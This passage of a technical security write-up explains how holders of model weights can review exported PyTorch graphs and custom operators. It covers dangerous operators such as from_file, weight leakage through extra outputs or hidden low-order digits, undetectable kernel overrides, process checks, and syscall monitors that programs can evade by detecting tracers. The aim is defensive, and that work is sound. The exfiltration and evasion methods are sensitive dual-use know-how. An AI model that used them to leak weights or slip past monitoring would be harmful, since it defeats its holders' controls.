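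Nabeel and Starov suggest a second scan, in which a language model reads the whole graph for suspicious sequences, such as reading a file and then sending data. They don't report how often the scan is right. It could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it isn't a basis for approval.

### Which PyTorch operators do more than arithmetic

Neither study counted such functions in PyTorch. There are probably fewer of them in PyTorch graphs, because PyTorch programs usually read their data in Python code that stays outside the graph. There are some, though. The schemas of the ATen operators are in PyTorch's *native_functions.yaml*, and a copy from an older release includes these, slightly shortened:

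```
from_file(str filename, bool? shared=None, int? size=0, ...) -> Tensor
_print(str s) -> ()
_assert_async(Tensor self) -> ()
_cufft_set_plan_cache_max_size(DeviceIndex device_index, int max_size) -> ()
_unsafe_index.Tensor(Tensor self, Tensor?[] indices) -> Tensor
```

The most dangerous operator is `from_file`. According to PyTorch's *torch.from_file*, it maps a file into memory and returns a CPU tensor that uses the file as its storage. With `shared=True`, it creates the file if necessary, and later changes to the tensor are written to the file. A graph that contains `from_file` and an in-place operator can therefore write to disk. Functionalization should remove the in-place write, but the graph could still read or create a file.

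According to PyTorch's *Function at::_print*, `_print` takes a string, so it prints fixed text rather than a tensor's values. This makes it less serious than it looks. `_assert_async` stops the program if a tensor's value is zero. In a comment above it, the developers note that they "need to specify this is side-effectful somehow", since the schema cannot express this.

Some operators can expose data from other tensors. Inductor uses `_unsafe_index` to mark indexing without bounds checks, so a wrong index in compiled code could read another tensor's data. `aten::as_strided` makes a view with any shape and offset, and it can reach parts of the underlying storage outside its input. If several layers' weights share one block of memory, an operator that receives one layer could read the others. The holders can prevent this by calling `.clone()` on each tensor before they supply it. `aten::empty`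 returns memory without clearing it, and PyTorch reuses memory from freed tensors, so the result may contain someone else's activations. Filling the new tensor with zeros avoids that.

| Operator | What it can do besides arithmetic | Core ATen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `aten::from_file` | Read, create or change a file | No |
| `aten::_print` | Print fixed text | No |
| `aten::_assert_async` | Stop the program, depending on a value | No |
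| `aten::_cufft_set_plan_cache_max_size` | Change a setting for the whole process | No |
| `aten::_unsafe_index.Tensor` | Read past the end of a tensor in compiled code | No |
| `aten::as_strided` | Read other data in the same storage | Yes |
| `aten::empty.memory_format` | Return leftover data | Yes |
| `_c10d_functional::all_reduce` | Send data to other processes | No |

Any of these can be in an exported program. Tracing an ordinary model can record assertions, `as_strided`, `empty` and collectives. Tracing a call to `from_file` would probably fail, because the older file lists only a CPU kernel for it. But an author can add the node by editing the graph, and PyTorch's verifier accepts any registered operator. Decomposing to Core ATen doesn't help much, because `run_decompositions` leaves an operator unchanged if it has no rule for it.

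Core ATen is therefore a useful starting point but not a list of safe operators. PyTorch's *IRs* (2022) states only that the set is functional, with no in-place or `out=` variants, and that the developers will add more operators. A reviewer who permits all of Core ATen may therefore permit new operators after an upgrade. To check whether an operator such as `from_file` belongs to the set in the installed copy of PyTorch, a reviewer can evaluate `torch.Tag.core in torch.ops.aten.from_file.default.tags`.

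A quick search of the planned allowlist finds many of the entries that need a closer look:

```python
import re
suspects = [s for s in schemas
            if re.search(r"\bstr\b", s) or s.endswith("-> ()")]
```

The search picks out operators that take a string or return nothing, including `aten::gelu`, which is harmless. It misses operators such as `as_strided` and `empty`, so somebody has to read the documentation for every entry at least once. That reading is manageable because the small model needs two entries and a typical language model needs a few dozen.

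### Collective operators

PyTorch registers its collective operators outside the `aten` namespace, and the ones that traced graphs normally use are under `_c10d_functional`. `all_reduce` adds up a tensor across a group of processes and gives each process the total. `all_gather_into_tensor` gives every process the tensors from all the others, so if each process starts with one slice of a weight matrix, they all end up with the complete matrix.

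Large models need collective operators because their weights don't fit on one GPU. `refused` will reject these operators at first, since the reduction type is a string and the group often is too. The reviewer should then allow only the strings the model needs and check which machines belong to each group.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) makes that check simpler by requiring each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave. A group for a model inside an enclave should therefore contain only machines in that enclave, and the presence of any other machine is a reason to reject the job. The draft also requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send to one another, which protects the data from anyone tapping the cables but not from another member of the group.

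### How permitted operators can leak weights

An operator list controls which calculations run but not where the results go. Suppose that a researcher changes one line of the small model:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    return self.linear(x).relu(), self.linear.weight
```

The graph still contains only `aten::linear` and `aten::relu`, and `refused` returns an empty list. The second output is the weight matrix.

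A reviewer who reads the output node will notice this, but data hidden in the last digits of a legitimate result is harder to notice. If the correct result is 2.317, a graph could round it to 2.32 and add a hundredth of a weight whose value is 0.47. The output, 2.3247, looks normal, but its last two digits reveal the weight. Almost any allowlist includes rounding, multiplication and addition.

Sometimes a person can recover weights without changing the graph. The original small model computes relu(Wx + b). Someone who can choose `x` and see the result could set the first input to 1,000 and the others to zero. If the first weight in a row is 0.3 and the bias is 0.1, the output is 300.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives roughly 0.3. An input of −1,000 reveals the negative weights in the same way. The layer has four inputs, so eight such vectors recover all 20 weights approximately. This simple method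 works on an experiment that feeds chosen vectors into one layer and returns the output, but not on a complete language model, which has many layers.

The composition attacks in the SL5 draft come from a compromised host computer, not from the program's author. Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism against these attacks. They suggest firmware that checks the sequence of tasks without trusting the CPU, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. They also suggest verified fused kernels, which would avoid depending on the chip's manufacturer but may be more work for the AI developer. The draft lists as an open question whether either approach is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

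Checking the sequence also wouldn't stop a malicious author. If a reviewer had approved the model above, firmware that runs only approved graphs would still run it and return its weight matrix.

The draft's backstop is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, which works regardless of what the graph does. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte at 8 bits each, so they would take 11.6 days to leave at one megabyte per second and more than three years at 10 kilobytes per second. The draft doesn't specify a rate. It assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other controls where that isn't true. The limit does little to protect small secrets, since 4,096 weights at 32 bits each would leave in under two seconds even at 10 kilobytes per second.

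Reviewers should therefore limit how much data the program can output, as well as which operators it can use. For each output, and for each buffer the program updates, they can record the shape, the data type and how often the program will run. An interpretability experiment that returns 4,096 activations for each of a million tokens sends out about 16 gigabytes. If the researcher needs only the average activation, the program can compute it inside the enclave and return 16 kilobytes. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of aggregation to save bandwidth, and it also leaves much less room to hide anything. Trusted code outside the graph can then round the results to the precision the researcher needs.

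### Why vLLM needs custom operators

A strict list of ATen operators would rule out much of the software that runs language models today, such as vLLM. When a language model generates text, each attention layer uses the keys and values (two sets of vectors) of all the earlier tokens, and vLLM keeps these in a cache. According to vLLM's *torch compile*, the attention operation and the shapes in the cache are complicated, but the output always has the same shape as the query, one of the operation's inputs.

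vLLM therefore wraps the whole attention operation in a custom operator, `torch.ops.vllm.unified_attention_with_output`. Dynamo doesn't look inside, and it captures the rest of the model as a single graph. vLLM then cuts this graph at a list of operators called `splitting_ops`, which usually means at every attention operation:

```
piece 0: embedding, first projections       ordinary operators
piece 1: unified_attention_with_output      custom operator
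piece 2: feed-forward layer, projections    ordinary operators
piece 3: unified_attention_with_output      custom operator
...
```

A model with 32 layers gives 32 pieces with attention and 33 without.

vLLM cuts the FX graph for speed. A CUDA graph, which is unrelated to the FX graph, is a recording of GPU work that the GPU can replay without waiting for Python. Some operations don't work in such a recording (vLLM's example is cascade attention), so vLLM runs the pieces that contain them separately. In newer source code, vLLM can also pass the `splitting_ops` list to Inductor, which then divides the graph during compilation.

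The 33 pieces without attention may be easy to review, although vLLM has other custom operators. The forum thread *Questions on piecewise torch compile design* mentions `outplace_all_reduce`, which wraps communication between GPUs. The attention operator deserves the closest review. In versions of vLLM from 2025, it received the layer's name as a string and used it to find the cache in the process's memory. The cache, which can hold data from many users' requests, wasn't among the node's arguments. All the layers call the same operator, so it only needs to be reviewed once.

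AMD's engine ATOM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM have the same need. ATOM cuts its graphs at two attention operators by default, according to AMD's *ATOM compilation & CUDA graphs guide*. TensorRT-LLM compiles in `fullgraph` mode, and NVIDIA's *Torch Compile & Piecewise CUDA Graph* tells developers to wrap any operation that PyTorch can't represent natively.

SGLang, another engine, now divides prompt processing without `torch.compile` by default, which takes 521 lines of code instead of 1,771, according to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026). This is simpler for the developers, but it records GPU kernels instead of named operators, so a reviewer gets no operator graph.

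### Five ways to deal with a custom operator

| Choice | Cost | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse it | None for the reviewer, but the experiment may be impossible | Highest |
| Rewrite it in ATen operators | Some programming, and often slower code | As good as for the rest of the graph |
| Use `triton_op` | Rewriting GPU code in Triton, and reading the kernel | Good, if the reviewer checks every memory access |
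| Admit a reviewed and pinned kernel | Days or weeks of expert time, again after each update | Depends on the reviewer |
| Run it in isolation | Splitting the graph and copying data on every call | Good for data the operator never receives, weak for the rest |

Rewriting a custom operator should be the default. The researcher usually knows what the operator computes, and many custom operators exist only because somebody already had the code in NumPy. A rewrite that matches the original but takes twice as long may be acceptable for an experiment that runs once.

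For fast GPU code, `triton_op` keeps the kernel visible to the compiler. It doesn't suit code that depends on a large C++ library. The reviewer also needs to understand GPU programming.

Reviewing and pinning a kernel means reading all of its source, building it and making sure the same binary runs every time. This makes sense for an operator that many experiments share, such as vLLM's attention operator, but rarely for one that a single researcher will use for a week. A library with a long public history is easier to trust than new code, but the reviewer still has to read the version that will run.

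To isolate a custom operator, the holders cut the graph before and after it, much as vLLM does. They run the other pieces as usual and send the operator's inputs to a separate process with no access to the network, files or weights. That process returns a tensor as raw numbers, not as a pickle, and the main process checks the tensor's shape and type before continuing.

TensorFlow, like Nabeel and Starov, advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox. A sandbox around a complete model must hold the weights, whereas a sandbox around one operator may need only a few activations. That advantage disappears if the operator takes a weight as an argument, as `custom_linear` does. The operator can also hide data about its inputs in its result or keep data between calls, so the holders should start a new process for each job and apply the output budget as before.

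Copying activations between the GPU and CPU can be slow. An activation for 8,192 tokens with 8,192 16-bit numbers each takes up 134 megabytes. Moving it from a GPU to the CPU at 50 gigabytes per second takes 2.7 milliseconds, and returning a result of the same size takes another 2.7. If each of 80 layers has an operator that does this, the copying adds about 0.43 seconds to every pass through the model. That delay is tolerable for an experiment but not for a service with many users.

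### Four operators

A fused attention kernel, which does the whole attention calculation in one GPU kernel, is harder to judge than matrix multiplication. The reviewer should first ask whether PyTorch's own `aten::scaled_dot_product_attention` would work instead. That operator can be replaced with separate multiplications and a softmax, but a straightforward version has to store a score for every pair of tokens. With 8,192 tokens, 32 attention heads and 16-bit numbers, that takes 4.3 gigabytes per layer. Apple's tool for converting PyTorch graphs to its own format sets a precedent for keeping the operator whole. According to its *Supported ATen ops* list, the tool preserves this operator and two others instead of decomposing them. Apple wrote the list for compatibility, not security, but it also names exact overloads, and the tool supports no others.

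There is no good reason for a graph to read a file, because the holders can check the file, read it themselves, and pass its contents to the graph as an ordinary input. Whether to permit the NumPy wrapper depends on whether ATen has an equivalent operator.

| Operator | Main concern | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `aten::mm` (matrix multiplication) | It can carry weights into an output | Permit this exact overload, and limit the outputs |
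| Fused attention kernel | A custom version is opaque and may use a cache that isn't in the graph | Permit PyTorch's built-in operator. Admit a custom one only after reviewing and pinning it |
| `aten::from_file` | It reads files and can change them | Refuse, and supply the data as an input |
| `mylib::numpy_sin` | It runs arbitrary Python beside the weights | Rewrite as `aten::sin`. If a NumPy function has no ATen equivalent, isolate it on a CPU, or refuse it if it needs the weights |

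## Checking which code runs behind an operator's name

An exported graph identifies each operator only by name, and the process that runs the graph supplies the kernel. Code in that process can change the dispatcher's table of kernels, even for built-in operators. The graph therefore can't guarantee to a reviewer who permits `aten::mm` that PyTorch's own matrix multiplication will run.

### Replacing a built-in kernel

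The first of two examples in the PyTorch 2.13 documentation opens the built-in namespace with `Library("aten", "IMPL")` and replaces the CPU kernel of `aten::div.Tensor` with a Python function that computes `self * (1 / other)`. The results are almost the same as before, but dividing 41 by 41 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0.99999994 instead of 1.

The second example replaces the sine function. Condensed, it reads:

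```python
original = torch.library.get_kernel("aten::sin", "CPU")

def replacement(keys, x):
    if (x < 0).any():
        return original.call_boxed(keys, x)
    return torch.zeros_like(x)

lib = torch.library.Library("aten", "IMPL")
lib.impl("sin", replacement, "CPU", with_keyset=True)
```

The new kernel calls the original if any input is negative, and otherwise returns zeros. A test whose inputs include a negative number would pass.

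The `impl` method lets callers override a kernel by default, and raises an error only if the caller passes `allow_override=False`. PyTorch warns only the first time a process overrides a kernel, and any package can suppress that warning.

Overriding has legitimate uses. Hardware makers do it to supply faster kernels, and PyTorch's developers now do it too. Their announcement, *Native-ops DSL support in PyT core*, describes writing kernels for built-in operators in Python-based languages such as Triton.

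 A Python file in the dispatcher's table is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering.

### The same graph before and after

A short test shows why nobody can find the override in the graph:

```python
class Sine(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return x.sin()

x = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])
before = torch.export.export(Sine(), (x,))
# install the replacement kernel here
after = torch.export.export(Sine(), (x,))

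print(str(before.graph) == str(after.graph))    # True
print(before.module()(x))                       # tensor([0., 0.])
```

Both graphs contain one call to `torch.ops.aten.sin.default`. The tracer uses fake tensors, so it never calls the CPU kernel. The operator's schema hasn't changed. If `aten::sin` is on the allowlist, `refused` returns an empty list for both programs. Even the program exported before the override returns zeros, because PyTorch looks up the kernel at each call.

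A package can also register a fallback, a single function for a whole dispatch key. PyTorch calls it for any operator that reaches the key and has no kernel there. In PyTorch's example, a library opened with the special namespace `_` registers a Python fallback for the `Autocast` key. A hostile package could choose a key for which few operators have kernels, register a fallback for it and enable the key for the current thread. The fallback would then receive the arguments of nearly every operator call, much as a dispatch mode does.

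### When compiled code avoids the override

If somebody compiles the sine program with Inductor, the result should be correct again, at about 0.84 and 0.91. Inductor generates its own code for simple operators and doesn't call their registered kernels. For others it does:

| Operator in the graph | What Inductor normally does | Does a replaced kernel run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `aten::sin`, `aten::relu`, `aten::div` | Generates its own loop | No |
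| `aten::mm`, `aten::addmm` | Calls a PyTorch kernel, usually that of the `out=` overload | Yes, if the override covers that overload |
| An operator that PyTorch splits up first | Compiles the smaller operators | No, unless one of those has a replaced kernel that Inductor calls |
| A custom operator, or one that Inductor has no rule for | Calls the registered kernel | Yes |

Developers of new hardware run into the third case. In the forum thread *AOTAutograd incorrect lowering composite ops in inference_mode*, a user had registered a kernel for instance normalisation. PyTorch called the kernel when the back end received Dynamo's graph directly, but not when AOTAutograd processed the graph first. A user in *How to gracefully mask CompositeImplicitAutograd for different backends* had the same problem with an operator that enlarges images.

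The exported graph of the small model from the beginning contains `aten::linear`, but the compiled version calls the kernel of `aten::addmm.out`, which appears nowhere in that graph. A reviewer who inspects only the kernels of the operators in the graph would miss a replaced `aten::addmm.out` kernel. Running with `TORCH_LOGS=output_code` prints the generated code, in which calls that start with `extern_kernels.` or `torch.ops.` normally lead to registered kernels. The code that runs can change with the settings, since Inductor's autotuning may choose a matrix multiplication that Inductor generated itself.

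### Checking a Python process

The holders of the weights can check a Python process in five steps.

1. Start a fresh interpreter with an almost empty environment:

```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD=0 \
    /opt/torch/bin/python -I run.py
```

The `-I` option makes Python ignore its own environment variables and the user's private packages. `env -i` clears the remaining variables, such as `LD_PRELOAD`, which loads a native library into every program. It also clears `TORCH_PYTHON_NATIVE_USER_GRAPH_ORDER_FN`, which recent PyTorch source code reads on import, then imports and calls the function it names. The autoload setting stops PyTorch from importing installed hardware plug-ins.

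2. Use one pinned build of PyTorch, in a directory that the job can't write to. The version number isn't enough, because two builds of the same source can behave differently. PyTorch's developers once traced a failure to the order in which a build registered two overloads of `aten::ge`. Depending on the order, comparing a tensor with 0.5 returned either a tensor or a plain Python Boolean.

3. Import nothing from the model's author. It is safer not to install the author's packages at all, because an installed package can arrange for Python to run some of its code at start-up.

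4. Dump the dispatcher's registrations and compare them with a known-good dump.

5. Hash every native library that the process has loaded, and compare the hashes too.

For the fourth step, a reply in *Python DispatchKey missing for custom op* recommends two private functions. `torch._C._dispatch_dump` lists an operator's registrations and where each came from. `torch._C._dispatch_dump_table` lists the kernel that PyTorch would call for each key. The second is necessary because it includes fallbacks, which belong to a key and not to any one operator. This function collects both, along with the hashes and the names of the imported modules:

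```python
import hashlib, sys, torch

def snapshot():
    dump = torch._C._dispatch_dump
    table = torch._C._dispatch_dump_table
    ops = {name: dump(name) + table(name)
           for name in torch._C._dispatch_get_all_op_names()}
    libs = {}
    with open("/proc/self/maps") as maps:
        for line in maps:
            f = line.strip().split(None, 5)
            if (len(f) == 6 and "x" in f[1] and f[5].startswith("/")
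                    and f[5] not in libs):
                with open(f[5], "rb") as lib:
                    digest = hashlib.file_digest(lib, "sha256")
                libs[f[5]] = digest.hexdigest()
    return {"ops": ops, "libs": libs, "modules": sorted(sys.modules)}
```

It works on Linux with Python 3.11 or later. After the sine override, the `CPU` line for `aten::sin` would change roughly like this:

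```
CPU: registered at /build/pytorch/.../RegisterCPU.cpp:9120 [kernel]
CPU: registered at /srv/job/replace_sin.py:8 [kernel]
```

The known-good dump has to come from the same PyTorch build, because its C++ file paths are those of the machine that built PyTorch. It also has to come from a process that has done the same work, because PyTorch registers more kernels as it loads more of its own modules. The holders can produce the dump on an isolated machine by running the reviewed graph with random weights.

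A quicker way to check for accidental overrides is to look in `torch.library`'s `_impls` set for entries that start with `aten/` and end with `/CPU` or `/CUDA`. According to Debian's *library.py*, a copy of a PyTorch 2.6 source file, the set lists the kernels that Python code has registered through `torch.library`. Kernels registered directly through the lower-level interface don't appear in it.

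| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh interpreter | Overrides left by a notebook or an earlier job | Code that the installed packages run at start-up |
| Pinned build | A modified or unexpected copy of PyTorch | A fault or back door in the approved copy |
| No imports from the author | Overrides and start-up code in the author's packages | The same in a package that somebody approved too easily |
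| Dispatcher dump | Replaced kernels, new operators and fallbacks | A change to the Python objects through which a graph calls its operators |
| Library hashes | A changed native library whose registrations look the same | Python files, machine code generated in memory, and changes to a library after loading |

The dump is good evidence about packages that behave openly but weak evidence about hostile ones. The registering code supplies the location in each line as text, so a hostile package could copy the expected path. It could also replace the dump functions. The first three steps matter most because they keep such code out of the process, and the last two mainly check whether those steps worked.

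### Changes after the check

A snapshot describes the process at one moment. Another thread, or a module loaded later, can register new kernels. PyTorch also removes a library's kernels when the program destroys the `Library` object, so a hostile package could install a kernel for one call and then restore the original.

The holders can shorten the time in which this could happen. They first load everything and run the graph once on random weights, so that later calls need few new imports. They then take a snapshot, copy in the real weights, run the program and take another snapshot. They release the outputs only if the two snapshots match. This would catch a lasting change before the results leave the machine, but not a temporary one. It also cannot recover data that a kernel has already sent over a network.

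### Runtimes without Python

Most of these ways to change a kernel depend on Python, so one solution is to run the program without Python. AOTInductor makes this possible on ordinary servers. The holders compile the reviewed graph themselves and load the result from a small C++ program. Without a Python interpreter in the process, Python packages can't replace kernels, and dispatch modes and subclass handlers written in Python can't run.

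The C++ program still loads PyTorch's native libraries, which contain nearly all of ATen, including `aten::from_file`. Loading a native library can also still override a kernel. Custom operators need a native library of their own. For example, PyTorch's test of custom operators under AOTInductor requires a separate file, `libaoti_custom_ops.so` (Debian's *test_aot_inductor_custom_ops.py*). If the holders don't load such a library, its operators don't exist in the process. Kernels that PyTorch's developers have written in Python-based languages may be unavailable too, because *Native-ops DSL support in PyT core* still listed compiled versions for environments without Python as work to be done.

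ExecuTorch goes further because its builds can leave out operators. The function that generates registration code for ExecuTorch's custom operators takes a "selector" for this purpose, as Debian's *custom_ops.py* shows. A selective build works in three stages:

1. The developer lists the permitted operators, and the build tools generate registration code for those alone.
2. The linker puts the kernels for those operators into the finished program and leaves out the others.
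3. When the runtime loads a model, it looks up each operator by name. If it finds no kernel, it refuses to load the model.

A check against an operator list can fail if the checking script has a bug or if somebody changes the graph afterward. Neither failure can make the process run an operator that was left out of the build, because the process contains no kernel for it. The holders have to build from the reviewed allowlist. ExecuTorch's tools can also take the list from a model file, but then the model's author decides what goes into the program.

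| Runtime | Can a Python package replace a kernel? | Are unapproved ATen operators present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch in Python | Yes | Yes |
| AOTInductor with a C++ loader | No | Yes |
| ExecuTorch with a selective build | No | No, if the build includes only approved kernels |

A selective build doesn't remove the operating system's functions for files and networks. If a permitted kernel has a memory bug, an attacker might use it to run machine code that calls those functions directly. The holders must also trust the compiler, the linker, the runtime and the device drivers. ExecuTorch can hand parts of a model to separate back ends, which should get the same review or stay out of the build. ExecuTorch suits a small experiment on one device, but it isn't designed for a large language model spread over many GPUs.

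### Watching a program while it runs

Two studies from 2026 instead monitor what a model does to the computer by recording system calls. These are requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) presents RE-MOAT, a tool that relies on models in the same framework making very similar system calls. It has a separate allowlist for each framework and phase, such as loading a PyTorch model or running a Keras one. The researchers ran about 1,600 harmless models and checked every new kind of action by hand before adding it. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. RE-MOAT completes the framework's start-up work first, then turns tracing on just before the call being examined and off just after. It reports any action that isn't on the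 list.

*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, which learns what normal behavior looks like instead of using a list. It loads each model in a container and counts the system calls of each type. A one-class classifier, trained only on popular models from Hugging Face, flags models whose counts look unusual. DynaHug uses separate classifiers for text generation, text classification and feature extraction.

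| | RE-MOAT | DynaHug, all three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks detected | 31 of 31 test exploits, and 59 of 59 malicious models in an earlier dataset | 42 of 46 real malicious models, and 5,965 of 6,000 models with injected code |
| False alarms | 0 of 275 harmless models, and none among 77,974 models from Hugging Face | 47 of 6,046 harmless models |

RE-MOAT's exploits included the four TensorFlow attacks by Zhu and colleagues and four that used a previously undisclosed Keras flaw. It flagged 23 models on Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They didn't inspect the rest, so this test measures false alarms but not missed attacks. They also excluded about 12% of the files because of missing dependencies, and tested only the loading phase.

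The perfect score on the earlier dataset depends on what counts as malicious. It has 84 models labelled malicious. Digregorio and colleagues left out three that work only on Windows and relabelled one that did nothing malicious. RE-MOAT missed 21 of the remaining 80, or 26.2%. They then relabelled those 21 as harmless, mostly because they only print a message. This relabelling is reasonable for a tool meant to protect the computer, but it makes the comparison with other tools more favourable to RE-MOAT.

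DynaHug found all 25 real malicious models for text generation but only 13 of 17 (76%) for feature extraction, although the paper's text gives 92.8% as the lowest rate. The best evidence for the method comes from 1,000 text-generation models that the researchers injected with code using little-known Python packages. DynaHug detected 986 of them, while PickleScan, which looks for known dangerous imports, detected 44. DynaHug's overall false-alarm rate of 0.8% would be a nuisance for a site with a million models, but not for someone reviewing a few programs a week.

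Neither study ran exported graphs with an operator allowlist, and both tools can miss relevant behavior. Digregorio and colleagues point out that matrix operations make no system calls. A graph that returns its weight matrix as an extra output would therefore look normal. The model with `mylib::scale` in one branch of a `torch.cond` would also look normal if the test inputs never led to that branch.

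A program may also hide harmful behaviour when it detects that it is being traced. On Linux, a process can read a system file that shows whether a debugger is attached, and both tools trace programs the way a debugger does. Nambiar and colleagues assume that attackers don't use such tricks, and RE-MOAT has no defence against them. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) instead trace system calls from inside the operating system, where the program can't detect the tracer. Their tool found 41 malicious models among 145,000. DynaHug could analyse only 12% of the 41 because it handles only the loading of PyTorch files. Ali and Case still recommend using static checks alongside their tool, since some harmful code never runs during a test.

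Monitoring is most useful to the holders of the weights during the real run, when it may reveal a kernel that somebody replaced after the last snapshot. RE-MOAT only logs a violation, and by then a file may already have left the machine. A Linux filter called seccomp can block a forbidden system call before it takes effect. Once the process has loaded the weights and finished starting up, a reviewed graph should rarely need to open a new file, start a program or connect to a network, so the filter can block all three.
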